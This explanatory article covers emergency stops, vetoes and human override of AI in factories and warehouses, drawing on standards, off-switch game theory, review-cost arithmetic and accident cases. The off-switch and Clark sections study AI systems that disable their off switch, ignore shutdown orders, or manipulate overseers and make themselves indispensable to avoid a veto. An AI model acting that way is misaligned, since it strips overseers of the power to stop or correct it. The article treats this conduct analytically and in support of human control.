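# Kill switches and the human veto over AI in factories and warehouses

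## What it means to halt, override or veto an automated system

Automated systems do much of the work in factories, chemical plants and warehouses, such as moving machines, setting temperatures and flows, and placing orders. More and more of these systems rely on artificial intelligence (AI). The people who work with them usually keep some power to stop or correct them. "Kill switch" is the popular name for any means of halting a whole system at once, but most of the powers people have over industrial automation are narrower and differ in what they can prevent.

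An AI system in a warehouse might reorder goods that run low, assign robots to fetch and store them, and plan the robots' routes. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes the ordering part of such a system. One AI component decides that a product needs reordering. Then either another AI system picks the supplier and schedules transport, or ordinary software or a clerk carries out the order. Herrmann argues that in every version a person must be able to review the order first and change its timing or quantity.

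People can step in at several points. A buyer can hold an order or cut it in half. A shift leader can keep the robots out of one aisle for the afternoon. A worker who sees a robot heading for a colleague can press a red stop button. The site manager can turn the AI off and go back to a fixed rule, such as ordering more whenever fewer than 200 units remain. Someone who may not be on shift can change how the model will weigh late deliveries starting next month.

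### Four powers

The red button triggers an emergency stop, which halts a machine to avert or reduce a hazard. A person starts it with one action, and it takes priority over the machine's other functions. Depending on the type of emergency stop, power goes off at once or after a controlled halt. A protective stop also halts the machine, but it is triggered by a safety device, such as a laser scanner or a light curtain (a set of light beams across an opening). Neither stop involves judging whether the AI's plan was good.

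The site manager can switch from AI to fallback control, the simpler rules or manual operation that take over when the AI is off. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets operators turn the AI component on and off while the system runs. CSIRO likens it to a kill switch, which is a little misleading because the warehouse still has to order and move goods when the AI is off. CSIRO acknowledges that how well the warehouse does this depends on the parts that are not AI. It also warns that frequent switching may hurt performance in systems that work in near real time.

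The buyer has power over one decision. A veto blocks or halts an automated action without necessarily choosing what replaces it, while an override replaces the automated decision with another. In CSIRO's pattern, a person can do either before the system acts, or step in afterwards through a mechanism that returns the system to its earlier state. But *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification from ISO/IEC, cautions that some changes to a system's surroundings are irreversible, and names material processing and manufacturing as fields where this needs care. For example, no one can separate a batch of resin once it is mixed, although a buyer can often cancel a purchase order the same day.

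Herrmann calls a lasting change to the system, such as a new rule for future decisions, a reconfiguration, and explains it with an office coffee machine. Turning a knob to get more water affects only one cup, while changing the default affects everybody. If nearly everyone turns the knob, the default is probably wrong. Similarly, if warehouse buyers halve every order for the same product, their repeated corrections are a reason to fix the rule, but the pattern is hard to see if the system keeps no record of them.

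### Herrmann's taxonomy of interventions

Herrmann uses "intervention" to mean an exceptional, temporary change that a person makes to an automated process. He distinguishes six levels of intervention between letting a system run and shutting it down, and applies them both to continuous control, as in vehicles, and to separate decisions, as in ordering.

| Level | Continuous control | Separate decisions |
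|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause, then resume: automatic parking waits while children pass | Reject or delay: hold one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Take over for a while: drive past a construction site by hand | Modify the decision: enter data on special needs in an emergency |
| 3 | Change data, a threshold or a rule for now: slow down on a scenic road | Do the same for the current case: stop treating certain goods as a priority |
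| 4 | Make such a change as an experiment: raise an alarm threshold and watch what happens | Keep a route planner off one road to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
| 5 | Set a change for a coming period: reduce watering for some days | Delay one type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Change several linked processes: postpone a home's energy-hungry tasks until the sun is back | Hold an order that other deliveries depend on until a court rules |

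The levels rise with how much planning the person has to do, not with how forceful the intervention is. A pause at level 1 might save a life, but it takes only one decision. A single case can also involve several levels. Suppose an AI system warns that a pump is about to fail. The plant operator ignores the warning but keeps a spare pump ready (level 1). She then raises the pressure threshold that sets off the alarm (level 3) and checks whether the new threshold would still have triggered the past warnings that proved correct (level 4). In the process, she learns something about how far to rely on the alarms.

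Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their work, not from observation. He also reports that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind to test. The taxonomy is therefore useful for describing interventions, but it is not evidence of how well they work.

Unlike an emergency stop, which leaves the machine down until somebody restarts it, an intervention in Herrmann's sense ends by itself after a set time or event, and the automation takes over again and signals that it has done so. His example is the brake assistant in trucks, which sometimes brakes needlessly when cars merge close in front. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would avoid this. Herrmann says people hesitate to use an emergency stop because the restart is slow and costly, so they let a bad process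 run or find an unofficial way around it.

This is a good argument for a lighter control when the worst result of resuming too early is a wrong order. It does not apply to a robot cell with a person inside, where a timer that restarts the machine would be a hazard and the awkward restart helps protect the person.

### Approval before an action, and supervision during it

The power to reject an automated system's decisions can take two forms, which differ in what happens when nobody acts. Under approval, an order goes out only after someone agrees to it, while under supervision it goes out unless someone steps in.

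*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of stopping powers by a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, describes a range of autonomy for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human involvement. At one end, an agent only proposes actions for a person to approve. Further along, it carries out well-defined subtasks, or hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the far end, it runs continuously, subject only to a human override.

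Approval is practical for twenty supplier orders a day but not for every turn of every robot. Herrmann cites European Union ethics guidelines from 2019, according to which intervention in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. He adds that if people have to correct a system routinely, its owner should replace or reconfigure it. CSIRO's pattern also includes a built-in guard that lets the AI component run only under conditions fixed in advance, which limits the system without requiring anyone to watch it.

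According to ISO/IEC, an AI system can be controlled only if it shows its state to whoever controls it and accepts and executes their instructions. The person supervising it must also notice when something is wrong. People who have found a system reliable tend to check it less, which is known as automation complacency. People who distrust a reliable system waste effort on checks and can make the combined result of person and system worse.

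Workers have a veto in practice only if they can use it without getting into trouble. Herrmann notes that many employees will dare to reject an AI result, such as a request for maintenance, only if their organisation protects or encourages that choice.

### Safe states

A halt is useful only if it leaves the system safer than it was. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a halted system creates no further danger. CENELEC's *SIST EN 61508-4:2011* (2011), the European edition of a basic vocabulary for safety-related electronics, formally defines it as the state of the equipment when it is free from unacceptable risk.

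According to the note attached to that definition, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one, and some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. For example, if a robot is holding a heavy crate overhead and its grip needs power, cutting the power drops the crate. Whoever designs the stop therefore has to know whether the button makes the equipment safe or only turns it off.

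ISO/IEC also separate safety from performance. A system can be safe while failing to do its job, like a robot parked in a corner with a dead battery, or unsafe while doing exactly what its designers specified, like a robot that keeps to its planned speed in an aisle where people are now working. ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe. They use the term "out of control" only for an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance because communication has failed. A stop command has no effect in that state, regardless of the authority of the person giving it.

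### The right to stop and the right to force operation

A right to stop an automated system is different from a right to keep it running or disable its protections. The phrase "human veto" can obscure this difference because both rights let a person overrule the automation. When a safety device signals a stop, only the second right lets a person override it.

An absolute veto outranks every automated function and every other goal of the system. The international standard on emergency stops, as Perez quotes it, requires that the function "shall override all other functions". For software that pursues goals, Perez reports a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties cannot express an unconditional ban on ignoring an order to shut down. A large enough reward for finishing the task could outweigh any finite penalty, so the penalty would have to be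 infinite. To ensure that no number of delivered parcels can make up for one ignored stop, the designer has to rank the stop command first and let the other goals count only after it, much as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter before their second.

An absolute right to stop would guarantee that nothing else in the system could block or indefinitely postpone the command, but it would not bring an immediate standstill. A moving train needs its braking distance, and a chemical process may have to be shut down in steps. Perez points out that Benavoli's scheme also depends on surroundings that can handle the move to a safe state.

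An absolute right to force a machine to run would be far more dangerous than an absolute right to stop it. Someone with that right could keep a robot moving even though its scanner had detected a person. In a chemical plant, they could defeat the safety instrumented system, the separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. The two rights also cannot both be absolute over the same machine, because if a manager can always make a robot run, a worker who presses the red button can only request a stop.

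Some systems already deny people the final say. Perez cites certified flight controls, which can take control away from the crew to keep an aircraft within its limits. Herrmann also allows that a system might end a person's intervention if it could lead to danger. Both arrangements prevent people from having the final say on everything, but they leave room for an absolute right to stop the system, at least on the ground, where stopping is usually safer.

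Which right a person exercises by turning off a component depends on what happens to the hazard, and the wording alone doesn't show this. A truck driver who switches off the brake assistant is stopping an automated system, but the effect is to remove a protection while a heavy vehicle keeps moving. Halting the pump that cools a reactor also removes a protection. For single decisions, an absolute override is a larger power than an absolute veto. A dispatcher who vetoes a robot's route leaves the robot waiting, while one who can impose any route could send it through an aisle full of people.

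### Perez's four questions

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a single mechanical act, when it is a practice that needs people with authority and reasons to act. He proposes four questions for any stop: what can be stopped, and at what risk; who may stop it; what evidence justifies stopping; and whose knowledge counts in that decision.

A working stop button that anyone may press does not guarantee a stop. Escalators have such buttons, and the hazard is in plain sight and takes no expertise to recognise. Yet in February 2026 a man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone used the stop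 button within about two minutes, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

Who can stop a system depends on the technology. In a California oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A passenger who pulls the alarm on a current British train between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. Perez finds that the developer of an AI agent, the company using it and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of the system.

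Perez designed the questions for stopping a running system, but they also apply to rejecting a purchase order, and they show how much that differs from pressing the red button in the same warehouse. The button stops a robot, anyone nearby may press it, and a person in the robot's path is enough evidence. With the order, what anyone can still stop depends on whether the supplier has shipped. The authority probably belongs to one buyer, and the evidence is a sales forecast that the buyer disagrees with. The buyer may know of a cancelled promotion missing from the model's data, or may only be guessing.

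## Why give a person the last word

The most familiar reason for letting people overrule a machine is that they may know something missing from its sensor data and records. A buyer, for example, may have heard that a promotion was cancelled. Other common reasons are that the system may pursue a badly specified goal, that nobody can test for all of its failures in advance, and that someone must answer for the result. All four reasons support some human power over the machine, but they support different powers, and none shows that a person should approve every action.

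### The reasons and their limits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that even a robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted might need an off switch, because it may lack one key fact that the owner has and so may choose a course the owner knows to be disastrous. This reason weakens as companies record more. Once the promotion calendar feeds into the ordering model, the buyer's knowledge of promotions is no longer an advantage. The model also has years of sales data that the buyer has never read, so each has information the other lacks, and only field data can show whose errors are worse. The buyer still has an advantage on anything nobody thought to record, and a company can't list those things in advance.

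A machine may also have all the facts but a badly specified goal. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a preprint about human override, recalls a Tetris-playing program that paused the game forever to avoid losing. He also cites an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained systems harder and harder to score well on a stand-in for human judgement. The score kept rising, while performance on the real target peaked and then fell. The "real" target was itself a model imitating human raters, so the result is somewhat artificial. A person can catch this sort of failure only if they have some view of the goal besides the score. A shift leader whose bonus depends on boxes packed per hour has the same bad goal as a packing system that maximises that number.

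As for testing, Clark cites work by Langosco and colleagues on systems that pursue the right goal in training but, in unfamiliar conditions, keep their skills and pursue the wrong one. Testing can also miss rare failures. If a system performs 100,000 test actions without a harmful one, the true rate of harmful actions could still be about 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the test conditions match real use. The person has not practised for unfamiliar conditions either. Untested failures are still a better argument for a stop than for an override, because the person only has to see that something is wrong to halt a system, but has to know what would be right to override it.

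Accountability is the reason for a human veto that people most often apply too broadly. A court or an employer can hold a person or a company to account but can do little to a forecasting model. That is a good reason to put a named person in charge of the system, with the power to halt it, but not to make a clerk sign off each order. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each order approves 2,880 in an eight-hour shift and takes the blame for decisions he has barely read.

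Making a person responsible for an AI system also seems to achieve little unless that person can stop it. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, those involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational, economic or societal harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. The percentages are rough because language models did the classifying.

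### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a robot would have any reason to leave its own off switch alone. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. They modeled the problem as a two-player game in which a person and a robot both aim for what is best for the person.

The robot is considering one action. Its value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. The person knows U, while the robot knows only how likely the different values are. The robot moves first and has three options:

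- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

If the robot decides alone, it should act when the average value, E[U], is above zero and switch itself off otherwise. That gives max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a perfectly rational person allows the action whenever U is positive and blocks it whenever U is negative, which gives E[max(U, 0)] on average. The second quantity is never below the first:

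E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

A choice made after learning an action's payoff can't be worse, on average, than one made before. Suppose a robot plans to restack a pallet, and restacking has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 30. If the robot acts at once, its average gain is 8 − 6 = 2. If it waits for a person who knows which case it is, the average gain is 8, because the person blocks every loss. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the person prevents.

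The benefit comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If the action were certain to be good, the person would always approve it and waiting would add nothing. The person's decision must also depend on U. A lightning strike can switch the robot off too, but it carries no information about whether the action was a mistake.

For most industrial software, the designer decides whether it defers to a person, and the same inequality applies to that decision. The inequality supports giving a person the last word, but it depends on strong assumptions. The person has to know the value of the action and judge it without error, without using time or resources.

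### When the person makes mistakes

If the person in the pallet example misjudges good and bad actions with the same probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 14e. That is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 43%, so even a rather poor judge would help. The person has to be more accurate to add anything as the robot improves. If 99% of its restacking plans are good, acting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so the person helps only if they err less than about 3% of the time.

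Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] measures how strongly that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the person's decision, and the second is the loss from overruling if it were random. If the person's choices are unrelated to U, the first term is zero and deferring to them can only do harm. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

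*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the earlier result by solving the game for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys blindly if and only if the person is rational. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a machine that always does as it is asked may be unsafe, but adds that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not have to accept every refusal.

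These results don't justify letting factory machines decide when to obey, because they assume that the machine has a correct model of the person and of its own uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes games in which that assumption fails. In one, a programming error makes the robot ignore an instruction to shut down in 5% of cases, and each failure loses 50. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5, but the most anyone can gain is 2, so the person would be better off without the robot. A theorem about when a robot should defer doesn't protect against a bug in the code that makes it defer, so the person needs a stop that works regardless of what the software computes.

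Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person has all the relevant knowledge. In a warehouse, that knowledge is divided between the buyer, who knows about the promotion, and the model, which tracks the sales pattern. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that it can be a mistake for the AI to always defer to the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

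In one example, an AI assistant deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and -1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code has a payoff of 5 on version 2.0 and -5 on version 1.0, which it crashes.

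If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code is waiting, so they refuse on version 1.0, where the average outcome is negative, and agree on version 2.0, where it is positive. This policy is worth 1 on average. A better policy, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run old code without asking, because little can go wrong, and to ask only about new code. The person loses nothing they could have used, and when the assistant asks, they now know that the risky code is waiting.

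Garber and colleagues also prove that one side can make the decision alone if it knows everything the other knows, or if the other can pass on everything it has observed. For a plant, this means that a screen showing the AI's reasons for acting may strengthen the operator's veto more than a larger button would. But partial improvements do not always help, and the paper constructs cases in which giving the person more information means that the AI should defer less often.

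*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions, and at each one the AI either acts or asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for asking and another for overseeing. In its version of the off-switch problem, if the AI asks about good and bad proposals alike, the person can't tell from the request which kind it is. They then either approve everything, so the penalty for asking brings no benefit, or block good proposals along with the bad. The same problem arises when a warehouse system asks for approval of every order, unless the clerk has some other way to tell the orders apart.

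### What review is worth

Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the original game require human feedback to be free. It is not free in a business, and a simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a share b of a system's actions is harmful, each at a loss of L, and each of the rest is worth G. A reviewer looks at every action before it happens, misses a share m of the harmful ones, wrongly blocks a share a of the good ones, and costs c per action. The average gain from review is

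bL(1 − m) − (1 − b)Ga − c

The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, the second is the value of the good actions they block, and the third is the cost of their time. In an invented example, a harmful action loses 5,000 and a good one is worth 1. The reviewer misses 30% of the harmful actions and blocks 2% of the good ones. Each review takes ten seconds at a wage of 30 an hour, so it costs about 0.083.

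| Harmful share (b) | Harm prevented | Good actions lost | Reviewer's time | Gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.50 | 0.02 | 0.083 | about +3.40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.083 | about +0.25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.02 | 0.083 | about −0.07 |

Reviewing every action breaks even when about 1 in 34,000 is harmful. Below that rate, review costs more than it saves, even though the reviewer still catches 70% of the harmful actions. At 100,000 actions a day, review would take about 278 hours of work. If one of those actions is harmful, review saves 3,500 a day on average and costs about 10,300 in wages and blocked orders.

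The break-even rate is close to 3 in 100,000. A test of 100,000 actions that finds no harmful ones can rule out only rates above about that level, so a company with that result could not tell whether full review pays. The formula also treats m as fixed, but automation complacency would raise both m and the break-even rate. If good actions are valuable, the losses from wrongly blocking them can outweigh the harm that review prevents. With G at 50 and a reviewer who blocks 8% of good actions, review loses money even when 1 action in 1,000 is harmful.

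The obvious improvement is to review only some actions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for entries that software reads from documents. Review is worthwhile if the probability that an entry is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review, c is the reviewer's cost and L is the cost of an error. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose r is 0.1% and c is still 0.083. If an error would cost 5,000, the entry is worth reviewing when its probability of being right is below about 99.9%. If an error would cost 1, the threshold falls to about 92%. A single confidence threshold for all entries would be wrong for most of them. The rule leaves out delays in the queue and differences in skill between reviewers.

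*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers errors that spread because later actions build on earlier, unchecked ones. If errors don't spread, the best policy in its model is to review every action when the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. When errors do spread, partial review can be best. In the paper's example, the expected harm is only a third of the review cost, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

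Simulations show that a reviewer can raise or lower an AI system's overall accuracy, depending on how accurate the reviewer is. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of an environmental AI system, the system alone was right 92.7% of the time. Passing doubtful cases to a simulated reviewer with 95% accuracy raised this to 93.6%, but one with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%.

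Reviewers may follow this kind of arithmetic fairly well if given the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked AI systems to review financial statements, with prices set so that a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When told the true rate, almost all of them checked either everything or nothing, and they switched near the break-even point. People in a warehouse rarely know the error rate, so they usually can't decide this way.

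### A stop held in reserve

A person with the power to stop the system doesn't have to spend time on each action. The company pays to install the stop, maintain it and train people to use it, but on a day when nothing goes wrong, it takes up almost nobody's time. The main drawback in daily operation is needless use, which can be serious. Perez notes that even an unwarranted stop of an escalator can injure riders.

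In another invented case, a faulty update makes an ordering system send out 20 harmful orders an hour, each at a loss of 5,000. Someone who stops it after one hour, instead of at the end of an eight-hour shift, prevents 140 of those orders and saves 700,000. But a stop can't prevent a single harmful order that ships before anyone notices. Stops suit harm that repeats or grows slowly enough for people to see it, while prior approval is worthwhile for actions that are severe, hard to reverse and not too rare. Most warehouses have both kinds, which is a reason to require approval for a short list of actions and rely on a stop for the rest.

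A stop held in reserve works only if people are still likely to use it. Clark argues that people can keep the capacity to veto an AI while their propensity to do so falls towards zero. Suppose an AI agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled. Any veto then threatens the goal, so the agent gains from making one less likely, for example by becoming indispensable or by influencing the few people who hold the switch. Clark argues that even a goal of human welfare need not prevent this, because an agent that adds up everyone's welfare would give little weight to a handful of manipulated overseers. The reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on a premise that removes the uncertainty that makes deference worthwhile in the off-switch game. Clark admits that his main claim is "nearly analytic" once its conditions are in place, and that present evidence runs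 against his conjecture that such agents are the norm. When he gave eight AI models the premises, six derived the incentive in most of their answers, which shows that they can follow the argument but not that they would act on it. The distinction between capacity and propensity is useful even when no AI is trying to prevent a veto. A year without vetoes may mean that operators have good grounds to trust the system, or that they no longer see enough of its work to object.

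## The emergency stop on a factory robot

The emergency stop on a factory robot comes closer to an absolute veto than most industrial controls. It may go unused for years, but when someone needs it, it has to work even if the software that moves the robot has failed.

Industrial robots usually work in a cell, an area with a fence or sensors around it. Suppose an arm in one cell lifts metal castings from a conveyor and loads them into a press. AI software picks out a casting in the camera images and plans the arm's path. A worker outside the cell sees a colleague inside and hits the red emergency stop button.

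### From the button to the brakes

In a typical cell, the press sets off these steps:

1. The button forces open two pairs of electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Current flows through both circuits while the robot runs, so a severed cable has the same effect as a press.
2. A safety controller, a device that handles only safety functions, detects the loss of current in either circuit and triggers the stop.
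3. The drives, which feed power to the motors, stop turning them, either at once or after slowing the arm. Springs clamp the brakes shut on the joints as soon as the brakes lose power.
4. A latch holds the button in, and the robot cannot start.
5. After checking the cell, someone twists or pulls the button back out. The robot still does not move.
6. Someone gives a separate start command.

The emergency stop works independently of the AI planner. To move, the drives need both a command from the planner and an enable signal from the safety controller, and pressing the button cuts the enable signal. The stop therefore still works if the planner has frozen, misread an image or received a faulty update. A separate circuit avoids the programming-error problem from the off-switch game, and it lets a company replace a simple planner with a complicated learned one without making the stop less reliable.

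The separate restart matters more when software plans the robot's movements, because the planner may still hold a path it worked out before the stop. Someone may have moved a casting or climbed into the cell since then.

### The requirements of ISO 13850

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops on most machines. It requires that a single action trigger the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and take priority over all other functions. The stop must also leave other protections working, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine.

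The standard also requires a design that lets people press the button without having to think about the consequences first. Engineers therefore have to find out in advance what a sudden halt could do. For example, a magnetic chuck, which grips a metal part by magnetism, may need to stay on after the stop so that it does not release the part. The engineers may also have to choose a suitable braking rate or a fixed shutdown sequence. Some machines become more dangerous when they lose power, and the standard does not apply to a machine if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

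An emergency stop button normally has to stop the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only a section of the machinery, called its "span of control", where halting all linked machines could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The person at the button must then be able to tell which machinery it stops. In a row of ten cells, separate spans keep nine robots working when one stops, but a worker in a hurry might press the button for the wrong cell. The standard allows spans to overlap, which reduces that risk.

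The 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops on machinery, is the third and replaced one from 2006. ISO began a periodic review in October 2025, and the 2015 text was still the published version as of April 2026. Where a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from ISO 13850, the more specific standard takes precedence. For industrial robots, that standard is ISO 10218.

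### Stop categories

A separate standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways to stop a machine. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, explains what each means for a robot.

| Stop category | What the arm does | Power to the motors | Allowed for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path | Goes off at once | Yes |
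| 1 | The arm slows down along its planned path | Goes off once the arm stands still | Yes |
| 2 | The arm slows down under control and holds its position | Stays on, while the safety system checks that the arm does not move | No |

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, which is why Universal Robots uses it when the safety system itself has a fault. But the arm may swing off its path or slow so abruptly that it drops its load. Category 1 stops the arm more smoothly, but the drives have to keep working for another moment. Designers usually add a time limit, after which the safety controller cuts the power whether or not the arm has slowed as planned.

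Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* notes that ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. This is probably because a motor with power can still move. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a rescuer who reaches under the arm depends on electronics to detect and react to any movement. After a category 0 or 1 stop, the motors have no power to move the arm, but the brakes must still hold its weight.

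Category 2 is useful for routine pauses. If a worker loads parts by hand every minute, the robot can stand still under power while the worker is close and resume once the worker moves away. Cutting the power each time would slow the work and wear the brakes, and people might try to bypass the safety device.

### Faults in the stop itself

A stop circuit has two sets of contacts because it can fail without anyone noticing, since nobody uses it on a normal day. If each set failed to open once in 10,000 presses and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million presses. In practice, the failures are not fully independent, because water in the housing or a badly fitted button can disable both sets.

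The emergency stop's two circuits help only if someone finds a fault in one before the other fails too. The safety controller therefore compares them each time someone presses the stop button. If only one opens, the robot still stops, but the controller blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.

Engineers call this arrangement a Category 3 architecture, a term unrelated to stop categories. According to Universal Robots, its main property is that a single fault cannot cause the loss of the safety function. The reliability of the whole function depends on its architecture, the quality of its parts and the share of faults that its self-checks detect. These factors determine its performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

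Robot makers commonly build their stop functions to level d. At that level, the average rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation. A group of 1,000 robots running around the clock could still have up to nine such failures a year. Each would matter only if someone needed the stop before anyone found the fault, so testing the button regularly reduces the risk.

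Performance levels cover hardware faults and errors in the safety software, but not whether a person will see the danger in time. In practice, the person is less reliable than the hardware and software.

### Why guards come first

ISO 13850 describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. Human reaction time helps justify this rule. Suppose an arm moves at 2 metres per second, the stop circuit takes a tenth of a second to react, and the brakes slow the arm by 8 metres per second every second. If a light curtain triggers the stop, the arm travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres during it, a total of 0.45 metres. If a person needs one second to notice the danger and hit the button, the arm travels another 2 metres, for a total of 2.45 metres.

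Guards also work when nobody is watching. A fence keeps people out, and a switch on its gate triggers a protective stop when the gate opens. The emergency stop button is still useful for dangers the designers did not foresee, such as a casting that slips from the gripper and lands on the fence, where no sensor will detect it.

A fence can't protect people who share a workspace with a robot. Elektor lists four other methods from an older edition of ISO 10218, all of which work without anyone pressing a button: the robot stands still while a person is near, moves only when a person guides it by hand, keeps a safe speed and distance, or limits its force. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, gives maximum forces and pressures for each part of the body, drawing on a study by the University of Mainz.

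The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated that document and made the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicit. It also replaced the term "safety-rated monitored stop", for the first of the four methods, with "monitored standstill". The new name is better because a robot that waits under power while someone loads a part has not made an emergency stop.

### Two deaths in robot cells

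In July 1984 an American die-casting operator entered the working area of a running robot, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, and he died. He had 15 years of experience in die casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. A button outside the cell could have helped only if a colleague had seen him and pressed it before the robot reached him. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which investigated the death, recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when they open, and sensors as a backup.

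The second case is more instructive because the machine had already stopped. In June 2016 the assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, entered a robot station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited the company for failing to use procedures that cut off and lock a machine's energy supply before anyone enters.

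Pressing the emergency stop before going in would have been better than nothing, since the robot could not have started while the button stayed in. But anyone outside could have pulled the button out without knowing four people were in the station. ISO 13850 states that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. That protection comes from a lock on the power supply, and only the person inside the cell has the key.

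A larger or more reliable stop button would probably not have saved either worker, because their safety depended on decisions made before the emergency. The first plant needed a barrier that nobody could pass while the robot was running, and the second needed a stop that only the worker could undo.

### When people do not press

A person can also have a working button, plenty of time and a clear view of the danger, and still not press it, as happened in the escalator death near Boston in February 2026. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), more than a dozen people passed the trapped man in 22 minutes, and two of them briefly tried to help. The inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 that morning and was preparing to open the station. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

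The two people who tried to help are the most revealing part of the case, because they were not indifferent, yet they pulled at the man and left the machine running. Perhaps they did not know about the button, did not think of it, or did not believe they were allowed to use it. Perez cites research on recordings of public conflicts from several countries, in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. Inaction on this scale therefore seems unusual, though a quarrel is easier to recognise than a man caught in a machine.

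WHDH (2026) reported that when the same escalator trapped a woman on 31 July, the person just ahead of her pressed the stop button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reported that the transit authority publicly praised that rider.

The authority's campaign about the buttons may well have helped, but there are other explanations. The first death had been in the news for months, so riders might have learned about the button that way. The person who pressed it was also nearby when the woman fell, while many of the people who passed in February were on the adjacent staircase.

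Assigning someone to watch may make more difference than posting a sign. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a rider who lost control of a cart and fell backwards on an escalator. The station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later. This is also a single case, but the manager knew who was responsible for stopping the escalators.

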